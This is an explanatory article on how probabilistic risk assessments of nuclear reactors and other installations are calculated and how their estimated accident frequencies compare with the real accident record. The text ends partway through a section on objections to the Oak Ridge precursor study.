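# How well probabilistic risk assessments have matched the accident record

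## How a probabilistic risk assessment arrives at its number

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often an installation such as a reactor, dam, chemical plant or spacecraft can be expected to have a serious accident. Engineers list the ways an accident could happen, estimate how likely each step is, and combine the results. They do this mainly for accidents so rare that there are too few past cases to give a reliable average. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

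A PRA for a nuclear plant usually estimates the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents with serious damage to the reactor fuel per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Some PRAs stop there. Others also estimate the frequency of large radioactive releases, and a few estimate deaths among people living nearby. Many regulators compare the result with a target. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty national organisations, in which 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year is a common benchmark for core damage. Several countries allow existing plants 1 in 10,000, which is also the US objective.

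### A small example

A hypothetical reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water through its core. The pumping must continue after shutdown because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. In this simplified example, only a loss of outside power can start an accident. That loss is the initiating event, the first disturbance in an accident scenario. Similar plants have had 5 such losses in 100 years of operation, so the analyst estimates a frequency of 0.05 per year.

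Two safety systems can keep that event from damaging the core. Diesel generators supply emergency power. If they fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can keep the water moving without electricity. The analyst draws an event tree, a diagram that starts at the initiating event and forks at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the probability of each branch along a path gives the frequency of that path.

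| Path after the loss of outside power | Calculation | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power works | 0.05 × 0.996 | 0.0498 | Core safe |
| Emergency power fails, steam pump works | 0.05 × 0.004 × 0.95 | 0.00019 | Core safe |
| Emergency power fails, steam pump fails | 0.05 × 0.004 × 0.05 | 0.00001 | Core damage |

The steam pump's failure probability, 0.05, comes from test starts. The 0.004 for emergency power is harder to get, because the whole system has never failed. The analyst uses a fault tree, which starts with a system's failure and works backwards to the combinations of smaller faults that would cause it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), this technique makes it possible to estimate a system's failure "even where no data on total system failure exist". The plant has two generators, and each fails on 6 demands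 in 100. Both must fail for the power to be lost, so the tree joins them with an AND and the analyst multiplies their probabilities (0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036). Both generators also feed the plant through one switchboard, which fails on 4 demands in 10,000. A switchboard failure alone would cut the power, so the tree joins it to the generators with an OR and the analyst adds its probability (0.0036 + 0.0004 = 0.004). Adding double-counts the case where everything fails at once, but the error is tiny.

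So the core damage frequency is 0.00001 per year, or 1 in 100,000, which engineers write as 10⁻⁵. In a real PRA, thousands or even millions of sequences can lead to core damage, as Siu and colleagues explain, and the total frequency is the sum of their frequencies. The probability at each fork depends on what has already happened. If the steam pump's controls run on batteries that the generators recharge, the pump is more likely to fail when the generators have failed.

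Multiplying 0.06 by 0.06 is valid only if the two generators fail for unrelated reasons. NASA's slide deck *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves of similar design on redundant lines, which fail together more often than their separate failure rates imply. Suppose one generator failure in ten has a cause that stops both machines, such as bad fuel. The pair then fails on about 9 demands in 1,000 instead of fewer than 4, and the core damage frequency more than doubles, to 2.3 in 100,000.

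A frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year is an average rate, not a schedule with one accident every 100,000 years. If the rate λ stays constant, the chance of at least one accident in t years is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The invented plant therefore has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of damaging its core in 40 years, and a fleet of a hundred such plants has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year. Accidents at a constant rate also cluster, with many short gaps and a few long ones, so a cluster is not by itself proof that the rate has changed.

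### From a single number to a range

None of the inputs is known exactly. Five losses of power in 100 years give an estimated rate of 0.05 per year, but a true rate of 0.03 or 0.08 could easily have produced the same five. Analysts usually handle this uncertainty with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability using data. Given the five losses and one of the simple starting assumptions that Siu and colleagues list, there is a 90 percent probability that the true rate lies between about 0.02 and 0.09. Fifty losses in 1,000 years would give the same average and a much narrower range, about 0.04 to 0.06.

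More data will reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but not aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. Even an analyst who knew the exact rate of losses could not say in which year the next one would come. Siu and colleagues use the example of a pump. The number of failures in its next series of starts is a matter of chance, while its underlying failure rate is a fixed quantity that nobody knows precisely. They add that where to draw the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is a modelling decision. When a PRA reports a range for core damage frequency, the range describes lack of knowledge about the rate and does not include chance variation from year to year.

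To carry the input ranges through to the result, a computer usually draws a random value for each input from its range, works through the trees with those values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the answers is the range of the result. The example is simple enough to do on paper if each input follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so that "three times too high" is as likely as "three times too low". In this example, the values above are medians, and the uncertainty either way is a factor of 2 for the power-loss rate, 5 for emergency power and 4.5 for the steam pump. Each true value has a 5 percent chance of lying above its range and a 5 percent chance of lying below it.

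If the errors in the three inputs are independent, they partly cancel. The logarithm of the combined factor is then the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms, √(ln²2 + ln²5 + ln²4.5) ≈ 2.31, which corresponds to a factor of about 10. Multiplying the three factors would give 45, but the error would be that large only if all three inputs were badly wrong in the same direction. With an uncertainty of about 10 either way, the core damage frequency has a median of 1 in 100,000 and a 90 percent range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000.

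Siu and colleagues use this same range as an illustration. Its median is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, meaning the true value is as likely to be above that as below it. Its mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, and its most likely value is only 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The mean is so high because it depends on the absolute size of errors, and a tenfold error upwards is much larger in absolute terms than a tenfold error downwards. For example, if the values 1, 10 and 100 in a million are equally likely, the median is 10 in a million but the mean is 37 in a million, nearly all of it due to the 100.

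For a lognormal distribution, the mean equals the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm (here 1.4). A wider range therefore raises the mean even if the median doesn't change. If the analyst widened the range from a factor of 10 either way to a factor of 100, the median would still be 10⁻⁵, but the mean would rise to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, fifty times the median. Comparisons with the accident record should use the mean, because the expected number of accidents is the mean times the exposure. For 10,000 reactor-years at plants like the one in the illustration, that is 0.27. Someone who used the median would expect 0.1 and might wrongly blame the PRA for the difference. US regulators also compare the mean with their guidelines.

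The published ranges are narrower than the full uncertainty. Siu and colleagues note that they typically cover only uncertainty in the inputs. They don't account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong, or for accidents that nobody put in the trees.

### Where the method came from

Reactor engineers wanted such numbers long before they could calculate them. In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford works, which ran the US government's plutonium reactors, proposed breaking a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and combining their probabilities. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) attributes this partly to the company's statisticians understanding too little about reactors and its engineers too little about statistics.

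Two attempts in the mid-1960s to estimate the likelihood of a major accident were no more successful. They were for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that one showed only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. The other estimated the likelihood at between once in 100 million years and once in 10 quadrillion years. The regulatory staff judged the estimates useless.

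Bell Labs developed one of the missing tools, the fault tree, in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. An early teaching example was a household water heater, whose tank bursts only if the relief valve sticks and one of three parts that should cut off the gas also fails. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer criticised the way regulators chose which accidents to guard against. They picked a set of "credible" accidents, required designs to survive them, and treated anything worse as too unlikely to consider. Farmer proposed considering the whole range of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences, and drew a limit curve on which larger releases had to be rarer. He made the curve stricter still for the largest releases because he thought the public minded one big accident more than many small ones.

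The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) combined these elements. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it from 1972 to 1975, with about 60 people and a budget of about $4 million. Wellock considers its key innovation to be the use of event trees and fault trees together in one method. The study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years drew fierce criticism, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew part of its endorsement in 1979, but the method remained in use.

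Other industries came to PRA by different routes. NASA began using fault trees in the 1960s but, according to Bartel, was backing away from them, unhappy with the large uncertainties, at about the time the nuclear industry adopted them. NASA later returned to the approach and now has a PRA procedures guide for its managers and practitioners. In the chemical industry, an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974. The consultancy Risktec's overview, *Quantitative risk assessment across major hazard industries*, names the 1978 study of Canvey Island, a cluster of plants near London, as one of the first major PRAs of petrochemical sites. Dam engineers adopted event trees later.

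### What it would mean for the number to be right

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many cases. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days. Her forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on about thirty of them. If it rains on sixty, she has been understating the chance, even though the weather on any single day didn't contradict her forecast.

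Calibration is easy to confuse with usefulness. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help at all in planning a picnic. A PRA can have the opposite fault. In the invented plant, adding a third generator of the same kind would cut the calculated core damage frequency by a factor of six or seven, while a perfect switchboard would cut it by only a tenth. That ranking could be sound, and worth acting on, even if both frequencies were ten times too low. (It would change if the generators often failed together.)

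Comparing analysts' estimates can reveal errors, but analysts who agree can still be wrong. Around 1970, General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Wellock reports that experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000, a gap so large that somebody must have been badly wrong.

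Calibration is hard to check for rare accidents because checking it takes many cases, and few exist. Suppose the invented plant runs for 40 years without an accident. If its true core damage frequency is 10⁻⁵ per year, the chance of this is 99.96 percent. If the true frequency is a hundred times higher, the chance is still 96 percent, so the accident-free record is barely any evidence for one figure over the other.

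An accident is stronger evidence, since it would be about a hundred times as likely at this one plant under the worse figure. But people hear about the one plant, out of hundreds, that had the accident, rather than choosing a plant in advance and watching it. With 400 such plants running for 40 years each, the chance of at least one core damage accident somewhere is about 15 percent even if every PRA is exactly right. That chance is too high for such an accident to refute the estimate, and the accident would not confirm it either, because much higher frequencies would also produce accidents.

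Siu and colleagues compare a PRA to a calculation of the odds with two dice. Seven is the most likely total but comes up only one time in six, and rolling a two does not show that the odds were wrong. They recommend comparing the causes of a real accident with the causes in the model. Even after a single accident, this can reveal a missing scenario or a bad assumption about how equipment behaves. It does not establish whether the estimated frequency was right. That requires a count of accidents over thousands of reactor-years and statistical tests that work with very few events.

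## How a very small probability can be tested

An analyst can test a claimed accident frequency by calculating how many accidents a fleet should have had by now at that rate, then comparing the result with the number that occurred. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to count.

### Expected and observed accidents

The analyst first defines the accident so that it matches the outcome the PRA calculated. Siu and colleagues list several definitions of core damage that reactor PRAs have used. In one major study, core damage began when the water fell to the top of the fuel in one type of reactor, but only when it fell to two feet above the bottom of the fuel in another. A PRA may also leave out earthquakes or cover only operation at full power, and accidents outside its scope don't count against it. It is best to settle the definition and scope before looking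 at the accidents, because afterwards it is tempting to choose them to include or exclude an awkward case.

Next comes the exposure. Suppose 125 installations have each run for 40 years, which makes 5,000 unit-years, and the PRA for each one claims an accident frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year. Multiplying the two gives an expected 0.05 accidents for the whole fleet. If accidents happen independently of each other, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them when the expected number is μ:

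P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

The table applies this formula to the claimed frequency and to two higher ones.

| True frequency per unit-year | Accidents expected | Chance of none | Chance of one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (as claimed) | 0.05 | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 30.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 96.0% |

If the fleet has had no accidents, its record is consistent with the claim, but it would probably also have had none if the true frequency were ten times higher. The usual upper limit is the frequency at which a record with no accidents would have had only a 5 percent chance. Solving e^(−5,000λ) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/5,000, so the record rules out frequencies above about 6 × 10⁻⁴ per year with 95 percent confidence. That limit is sixty times the claimed frequency. Lowering it to 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 unit-years without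 an accident, or 750 years for 400 installations.

One accident is harder to interpret. If the claimed frequency is correct, the chance of at least one was 4.9 percent, just under the 5 percent that many scientists treat as the threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. But among twenty such fleets, all with correct PRAs, the chance that at least one has an accident is 63 percent. A single accident is about six times as likely if the true frequency is 1 in 10,000, which is a reason to doubt the claim but not to reject it. It does not support a frequency of 1 in 1,000, since a fleet with that frequency should have had about five accidents. Two accidents would be much stronger evidence against the PRAs, because the chance of two under the claimed frequency is only about 1 in 800.

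### Starting from the PRA's own figure

The Poisson test either rejects a claim or fails to reject it. With Bayes' theorem, an analyst can instead start from the PRA's figure and calculate how much the accident record should change it. The starting belief about the frequency λ (the "prior") is often a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ) and whose mean is a/b, where a sets the shape and b is in years. The probability of k accidents in T years is proportional to λᵏe^(−λT). Multiplying the two expressions gives another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. The prior therefore acts like an earlier record of a accidents in b years, to which the analyst adds the real record.

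In one calculation, Siu and colleagues use a prior with a shape of 0.5 and a mean of 10⁻⁵, so b is 50,000 years. If the invented fleet has one accident in its 5,000 unit-years, the new mean is 1.5/55,000, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. With no accidents, it is about 0.9 × 10⁻⁵.

The fleet's observed rate is twenty times the claimed rate, but the estimate has less than tripled because the prior carries ten times as much weight as the fleet's whole history. Before the accident, the prior gave a chance of about 1 in 640 that the true frequency was above 1 in 10,000. After the accident, that chance is still only about 1 in 85.

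A less confident prior gives a much higher estimate from the same accident. If the analyst keeps the shape of 0.5 but sets b to zero, so that the prior contains no imaginary years, one accident gives a mean of 1.5/5,000, or 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is eleven times higher. Siu and colleagues warn that ready-made priors like these are meant for cases with so much data that the choice of prior hardly matters. For a real decision, they say, the prior should represent what is known about the frequency.

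Updating can also hide the failure of a prior. Suppose the fleet had five accidents, or one per 1,000 unit-years. Updating would move the mean of the confident prior to 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the observed rate. But under that prior, the chance of five or more accidents was only about 1 in 600,000, so the sensible response would be to discard it. An analyst who updated without checking how probable the record was under the prior would miss this.

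### The objection that PRAs do not predict

After the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns, critics pointed out that simple accident counts gave much higher frequencies than PRAs did. George Apostolakis, then a commissioner at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, started a project to answer them, which led to the guide by Siu and colleagues. The guide contains two objections to judging PRAs by accident counts.

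One view is that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) sets out what is currently known about possible accidents and how likely they are, as a basis for decisions. On this view, "PRAs do not make predictions".

A single accident can't show that a PRA is wrong, but a large set of PRAs can be tested together. Siu and colleagues add up the core damage frequencies of the US plants and get a 0.5 percent chance of an accident somewhere in the country in the next year, and 5 percent in the next ten. These figures assume that the plants and the knowledge about them stay as they are, which Siu and colleagues say will not hold because regulators have demanded changes since Fukushima. Even so, these are probabilities of observable events, and enough of them can be checked against what happens.

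The objection is stronger if a PRA's probabilities describe only the analyst's uncertainty. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) uses the risk theorists Aven and Heide's distinction between two standards of validity. A PRA can be valid because its numbers are close to the true risk, or because its probabilities adequately describe the analyst's uncertainty. No accident could refute a PRA that aims only to describe uncertainty, but it could still fail by ignoring evidence that was available when the analyst wrote it. The paper's list of flaws includes calculated frequencies well below the known frequency of the same outcome, and results that exactly match an external target.

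But regulators need more than a good description of uncertainty. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that is allowed at most 10 dangerous failures in 10 million flight hours. If analysts estimate 8 failures and the true figure is more than 2 higher, an unsafe system passes. Anyone who approves an installation because its number is below a limit is relying on that number being close to the real frequency, so the accident record is relevant.

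### The objection that plants differ and change

The other objection is to exchangeability, the assumption that installations are alike enough that the record of some can be used to estimate the risk of others. Siu and colleagues reject it for reactors. Calculated core damage frequencies for boiling water reactors in the United States alone range from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Owners have also changed their plants many times in response to accidents and PRAs. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, write that some people conclude nuclear risk is unknowable because each accident leads to changes, so the next one always happens at a plant that differs from the last.

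The objection is strong against using a worldwide average as the risk of one particular plant, but much weaker against the Poisson test. The test doesn't require the plants to be alike, as long as the analyst uses each unit's own claimed frequency. If half of the 5,000 unit-years come from units with a claimed frequency of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ and half from units with 2 × 10⁻⁶, the expected number of accidents is 0.045 + 0.005 = 0.05. This is the same as before, so the probabilities in the table's first row still apply.

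The same sum can include changes over time. Suppose the invented fleet has its accident, the owners improve every unit, and new PRAs claim half the old frequency. Over the next 5,000 unit-years, the expected number of accidents is 0.025. If a second accident happens in that time, the combined record is two accidents against an expected 0.075. If the PRAs were right, the chance of two or more accidents was about 1 in 370. The improvements may well have made the units safer, but they can't make the original estimate right, because it described the units before they were improved.

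*Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) reached a similar conclusion for real reactors by comparing PRA results with the accident record. It used Bayesian methods and some simplifying assumptions about how accidents are distributed. The record was enough to rule out the industry's figures at a very high confidence level, and the result held under any reasonable variation in safety standards over time and between regions.

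To estimate how the accident rate changed over time, Wheatley and colleagues compiled data on 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014 and fitted a Poisson model with a changing rate to those that cost at least $20 million. The rate fell from the 1970s, dropped after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and then levelled off at roughly 2 to 3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. They point out that insurers find stable patterns even though their customers also learn from accidents. But this approach needs plenty of data. They had about a hundred accidents above the $20 million threshold, many of them far less serious than core damage, and their database also covers mines and fuel factories. There are too few core damage accidents to fit a trend with any precision.

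In *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) object to the idea of a constant frequency. A real reactor has at most one core damage accident, so its "frequency" makes sense only within a model. The frequency is constant only if both the initiating events and the safety systems settle into a steady state, which design changes and a changing climate can prevent. This objection does not undermine the Poisson test, because the expected number of accidents can be a sum of different frequencies for different years.

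Their other criticism concerns how PRAs calculate accident frequency. The usual method multiplies the rate of initiating events by the share of time that the safety systems are unavailable. This underestimates the frequency if initiating events are more common when the systems are down. Suppose a system is down 10 percent of the time, and initiating events average 0.05 per year overall but are twice as frequent when it is down as when it is working. The simple product is 0.005 accidents per year, but the true figure is about 0.009.

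The exchangeability objection still partly holds. A fleet-wide test can show that a set of PRAs gives frequencies that are too low, but not which plants are responsible. The test also needs a claimed frequency for every year of exposure, and many installations ran for years before anyone did a PRA for them, so the analyst has to apply later figures to earlier plants. Wheatley and colleagues report that PRA specialists attribute much of the mismatch to scope, since many PRAs cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant. That is a fair defence of the calculation, as long as nobody presents its result as the plant's total risk.

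PRAs also depend on exchangeability. Siu and colleagues consider it approximately valid for components, so an analyst can use the failure records of pumps at other plants. They accept that a large gap between PRA results and worldwide accident statistics, together with knowledge of what caused the accidents, should lead analysts to re-examine their methods, but they don't say how large the gap would have to be.

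### How rarely anyone checks

Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, note that several industries use PRA widely but that much less academic research examines whether it is valid. Other safety methods have the same problem. The thesis *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries* concludes that validation is uncommon among researchers and that practitioners lack clear guidance on how to do it. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2021) surveyed papers published in *Safety Science* from 2010 to 2019 and found no link between how often authors tried to validate their models and the industry, country or model type.

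Rae and colleagues searched for empirical evidence on what PRA achieves and found very little, for or against. They reject the claim that PRAs are accurate enough to compare with a limit, mainly because teams of analysts have reached widely different results from the same data. This disagreement doesn't indicate whether PRAs tend to be too high or too low. The few direct comparisons with outcomes they found involve frequent events, such as subsystem failures. In the nuclear studies, those outcomes are then used as inputs to larger PRAs, so they are not an independent check on the final number.

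Rae and colleagues also looked for evidence that PRA improves safety more cost-effectively than similar methods without numbers. They think PRA, done well, probably does help people design safer systems, but they found no controlled comparison that tested this. The critics' evidence was no better: one author had written that fault trees underestimate risk, "often by many orders of magnitude", but when Rae and colleagues traced the statement to its source, they found a hypothetical assertion with no supporting data.

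## Nuclear reactors: calculated and observed core damage

The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, for typical American plants. More recent PRAs of US plants give almost the same average. Siu and colleagues collected results for 61 reactors, mostly from 2008 or later, and found core damage frequencies from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, with a mean of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

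The match is largely a coincidence, because WASH-1400 gave no figures for core damage from earthquakes, fires or floods, and the recent PRAs include them. The average has also fallen since the mid-1990s, when it was about 1 in 10,000. Siu and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in both the plants and the models. Even the recent figures cover only accidents during power operation, although a French study in 1990 found that the risk during shutdown could be about as high.

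For new designs, the calculated frequencies run from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The highest is one twenty-fifth of the average for existing US plants.

### Which accidents to count

Most lists of core damage accidents include Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). Operators' actions contributed to the first two, and a tsunami caused the third. Authors disagree about which other accidents to count, and the accident rates they published after Fukushima differ by a factor of twenty. Siu and colleagues compare estimates by Cochran, Gallucci, Kaiser, and Lelieveld and colleagues.

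| Estimate | What it counts | Accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran (2011), one reactor type | 3 Fukushima reactors, in 1,900 reactor-years at boiling water reactors with similar containments | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Cochran (2011), all power reactors | 11 reactors, including early experimental ones | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cochran (2012) | 6 reactors, without the doubtful cases | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gallucci, coastal sites worldwide | 6 reactors, plus partial weight for US near misses | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
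| Lelieveld and colleagues | Chernobyl and 3 Fukushima reactors, with a small downward adjustment | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Kaiser | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one accident | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gallucci, inland US sites | Same method as for coastal sites | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The highest rate comes from dividing the number of Fukushima accidents by the operating experience of the reactor type involved. Any group chosen because it just had an accident will have a high accident rate, so this figure is weak evidence of how accurate the PRAs were.

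The list of eleven includes accidents that melted very little fuel, such as the one at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969, which melted about 50 kilograms. A PRA's core damage frequency normally refers to widespread damage, so it is doubtful whether such an accident should count against it. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) uses a common threshold, the melting of 1 percent of the core. That leaves five reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

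Fukushima can be counted as one accident or three, depending on the calculation. Raju counts three because each of the three reactors also contributes to the reactor-years in the denominator, which is right for an accident rate per reactor. But the Poisson test assumes that accidents are independent, and a single tsunami hit all three reactors. Rose and Sweeting (2018) count Fukushima once for this reason in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*.

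Counting a multi-reactor accident once makes the PRAs look slightly more accurate. The sum of their frequencies is the expected number of damaged reactors, which is higher than the expected number of separate accidents if some accidents damage several reactors.

### Testing the figure of 1 in 20,000

By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had accumulated about 15,250 reactor-years of operation, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency figure that Raju uses. At a rate of 1 accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents over that period would be 0.76, and the chance of three or more would be about 4 percent.

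No power reactor has had a core damage accident since Fukushima. If an average of about 440 reactors have been in service since 2012, the world total is now roughly 21,000 reactor-years and the expected number of accidents is 1.05. The chance of three or more accidents has risen to 9 percent. The table shows the same test for two longer lists of accidents, counting Fukushima once in each.

| Accidents counted | Number | Chance of at least this many by end of 2012 | By late 2026 |
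|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 4% | 9% |
| The same, plus a British reactor in 1967 (Rose and Sweeting) | 4 | 0.8% | 2% |
| The same three, plus two at Saint-Laurent and one at Greifswald in East Germany (Raju) | 6 | 0.01% | 0.08% |

The result depends more on which accidents are counted than on fourteen extra years of operation. The record is enough to reject the figure of 1 in 20,000 with confidence if every partial melt is counted, but not if only the three large accidents are. The timing of the calculation also matters, because people tend to do it just after an accident, when the record looks worst.

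The evidence against the PRAs is mild if only the three accidents on the short list are counted. A frequency of 1 in 7,000 per reactor-year best fits three accidents in 21,000 reactor-years, but that record is only about three times as likely at this frequency as at 1 in 20,000.

WASH-1400 was also meant to describe only US reactor designs, and Chernobyl's Soviet design differed greatly from them. Wheatley and colleagues' regional totals allow a closer comparison. The United States, Canada, northern and western Europe, Japan, South Korea and India together had two accidents in about 12,600 reactor-years, compared with the 0.63 expected from WASH-1400's rate. At that rate, the chance of two or more was 13 percent. The Fukushima reactors were of American design, but WASH-1400 did not quantify the risk from tsunamis, so only Three Mile Island was within its scope.

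Siu and colleagues count one US accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, against an expected 0.19, which implies about a 17 percent chance of at least one. Rose and Sweeting count 3,731 US reactor-years through the end of 2011, and 95 US reactors were operating in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). The US total is therefore now about 5,200 reactor-years, which raises the chance of at least one accident to 23 percent.

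The American record of one accident in 5,200 reactor-years is consistent with WASH-1400's figure but gives it little support. The chance of exactly one accident in that time is 20 percent if the true frequency is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and 19 percent if it is 1 in 2,000, so the record gives almost no basis for choosing between them.

### Whether improvement explains the gap

Raju tested the much lower frequencies that manufacturers claim for new reactors. The French company Areva gave about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year for its European Pressurised Reactor (EPR). Raju started with a flat prior, which treats all frequencies up to some high limit as equally likely, and updated it with eight damaged reactors in 15,247 reactor-years. This gave a probability of 5 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true frequency was as low as Areva's figure. Counting Fukushima as a single event raised that probability to 3 ×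 10⁻¹⁸.

The flat prior is already very unfavourable to Areva's EPR figure. If the world's reactors had run for T reactor-years without an accident, Raju's method would give a probability of 1 − e^(−λT) that the true frequency was below λ. For the EPR figure, that probability is about 1 percent, so Raju would still have been 99 percent sure that the figure was too low.

A bigger problem is that Areva's figure is for the EPR, and Raju's record includes no EPRs. The usual reply to such comparisons is that plants have improved. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave this reply, among others, when they rejected the idea that the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio should have used a worldwide accident rate in its licence renewal application.

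Raju anticipated this reply with a second model, in which the accident frequency falls exponentially as the industry gains experience, by up to a factor of 50 in total. The probability that the EPR figure was right rose to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 10⁻¹¹ if Fukushima counts as one accident, which is still negligible.

But the result depends largely on the limit of 50. If the frequency is now 7 × 10⁻⁷ and was 50 times higher at the start, the industry should have had only about 0.14 accidents in its whole history. Raju's calculation therefore shows that a fifty-fold improvement would not be enough to reconcile that frequency with the accident record. Areva's figure implies that a new design is hundreds of times safer than the average past reactor, and the calculation does not rule that out. However, the main evidence for such a large improvement is the PRA itself. Accidents won't settle the question soon,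 because a fleet of 100 reactors at that frequency would average one in about 14,000 years.

For existing plants, the reply requires a much smaller improvement. Three accidents in 15,250 reactor-years is about 1 in 5,000, so a fourfold improvement would lower the rate to 1 in 20,000. Owners have made expensive changes. Wheatley and colleagues mention the Swiss plant Beznau, where protected safety systems costing half a billion dollars greatly reduced the calculated core damage frequency.

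The record of smaller accidents shows less progress. In one of the two databases that Rose and Sweeting analysed, the rate of all known incidents and accidents fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. A preliminary look at the other database showed no sign of learning after the first few hundred reactor-years. But both databases rely on what became public, and a count of incidents doesn't show how close each came to melting the core.

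### The Lewis review and the first count of near misses

Analysts measure how close plants have come to an accident by studying precursors, which are real events that completed only part of an accident sequence. The idea of studying them systematically came from a review of WASH-1400 that the NRC commissioned in 1977. The review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's core melt frequency was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. Afterwards the NRC stated that it did not regard WASH-1400's estimates of overall accident risk as reliable.

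The Lewis group also recommended that analysts make more use of operating experience by applying the methods WASH-1400 had used for hypothetical accidents to potentially serious events as they occurred. Oak Ridge National Laboratory began this work for the NRC in June 1979, less than three months after the accident at Three Mile Island.

One of its cases came from the Maine Yankee plant in February 1973. During a test after an ice storm, ice kept two valves from opening properly. The valves supplied water to pumps that would have kept the core covered after a small pipe break. No pipe broke, so the ice did no harm. The analysts counted the valves as unavailable for 360 hours. For cases like this, they estimated how likely a break was during that time and how likely the remaining safety systems were to fail. If the real event was an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, they took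 it as given and calculated only the chance that the safety systems would fail to handle it.

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, applied this method to the years 1969 to 1979. They screened about 19,400 event reports, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. They classed 52 of these as significant, meaning the chance of severe core damage had been at least 1 in 1,000. They estimated the frequency of severe core damage by adding the probabilities for these 52 events and dividing by 432 reactor-years of operation.

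The estimated core damage frequency was between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or 34 to 90 times WASH-1400's figure. The Three Mile Island accident contributed about half of the estimate. The other main contributors were a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California and a cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama.

Many of WASH-1400's inputs matched the event reports better than its total did. Minarick and Kukielka also used the reports to estimate how often initiating events occurred and how often safety functions failed, and many of these estimates were within a factor of 10 of WASH-1400's median values. That is a loose standard, because if two inputs to the same sequence are each five times too low, the sequence's frequency is 25 times too low.

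### Objections to the Oak Ridge estimate

According to the NRC, the report was controversial because its estimate was so high. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's safety organisation, reassessed the study and arrived at different failure probabilities. The disagreement was over whether staff could repair a failure in time. Where Oak Ridge assumed they could not, INPO put the chance that they would not at 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01, according to the NRC's *Proposed Minutes for the ACRS Subcommittee Meeting on Reliability and Probabilistic Assessment* (1983).

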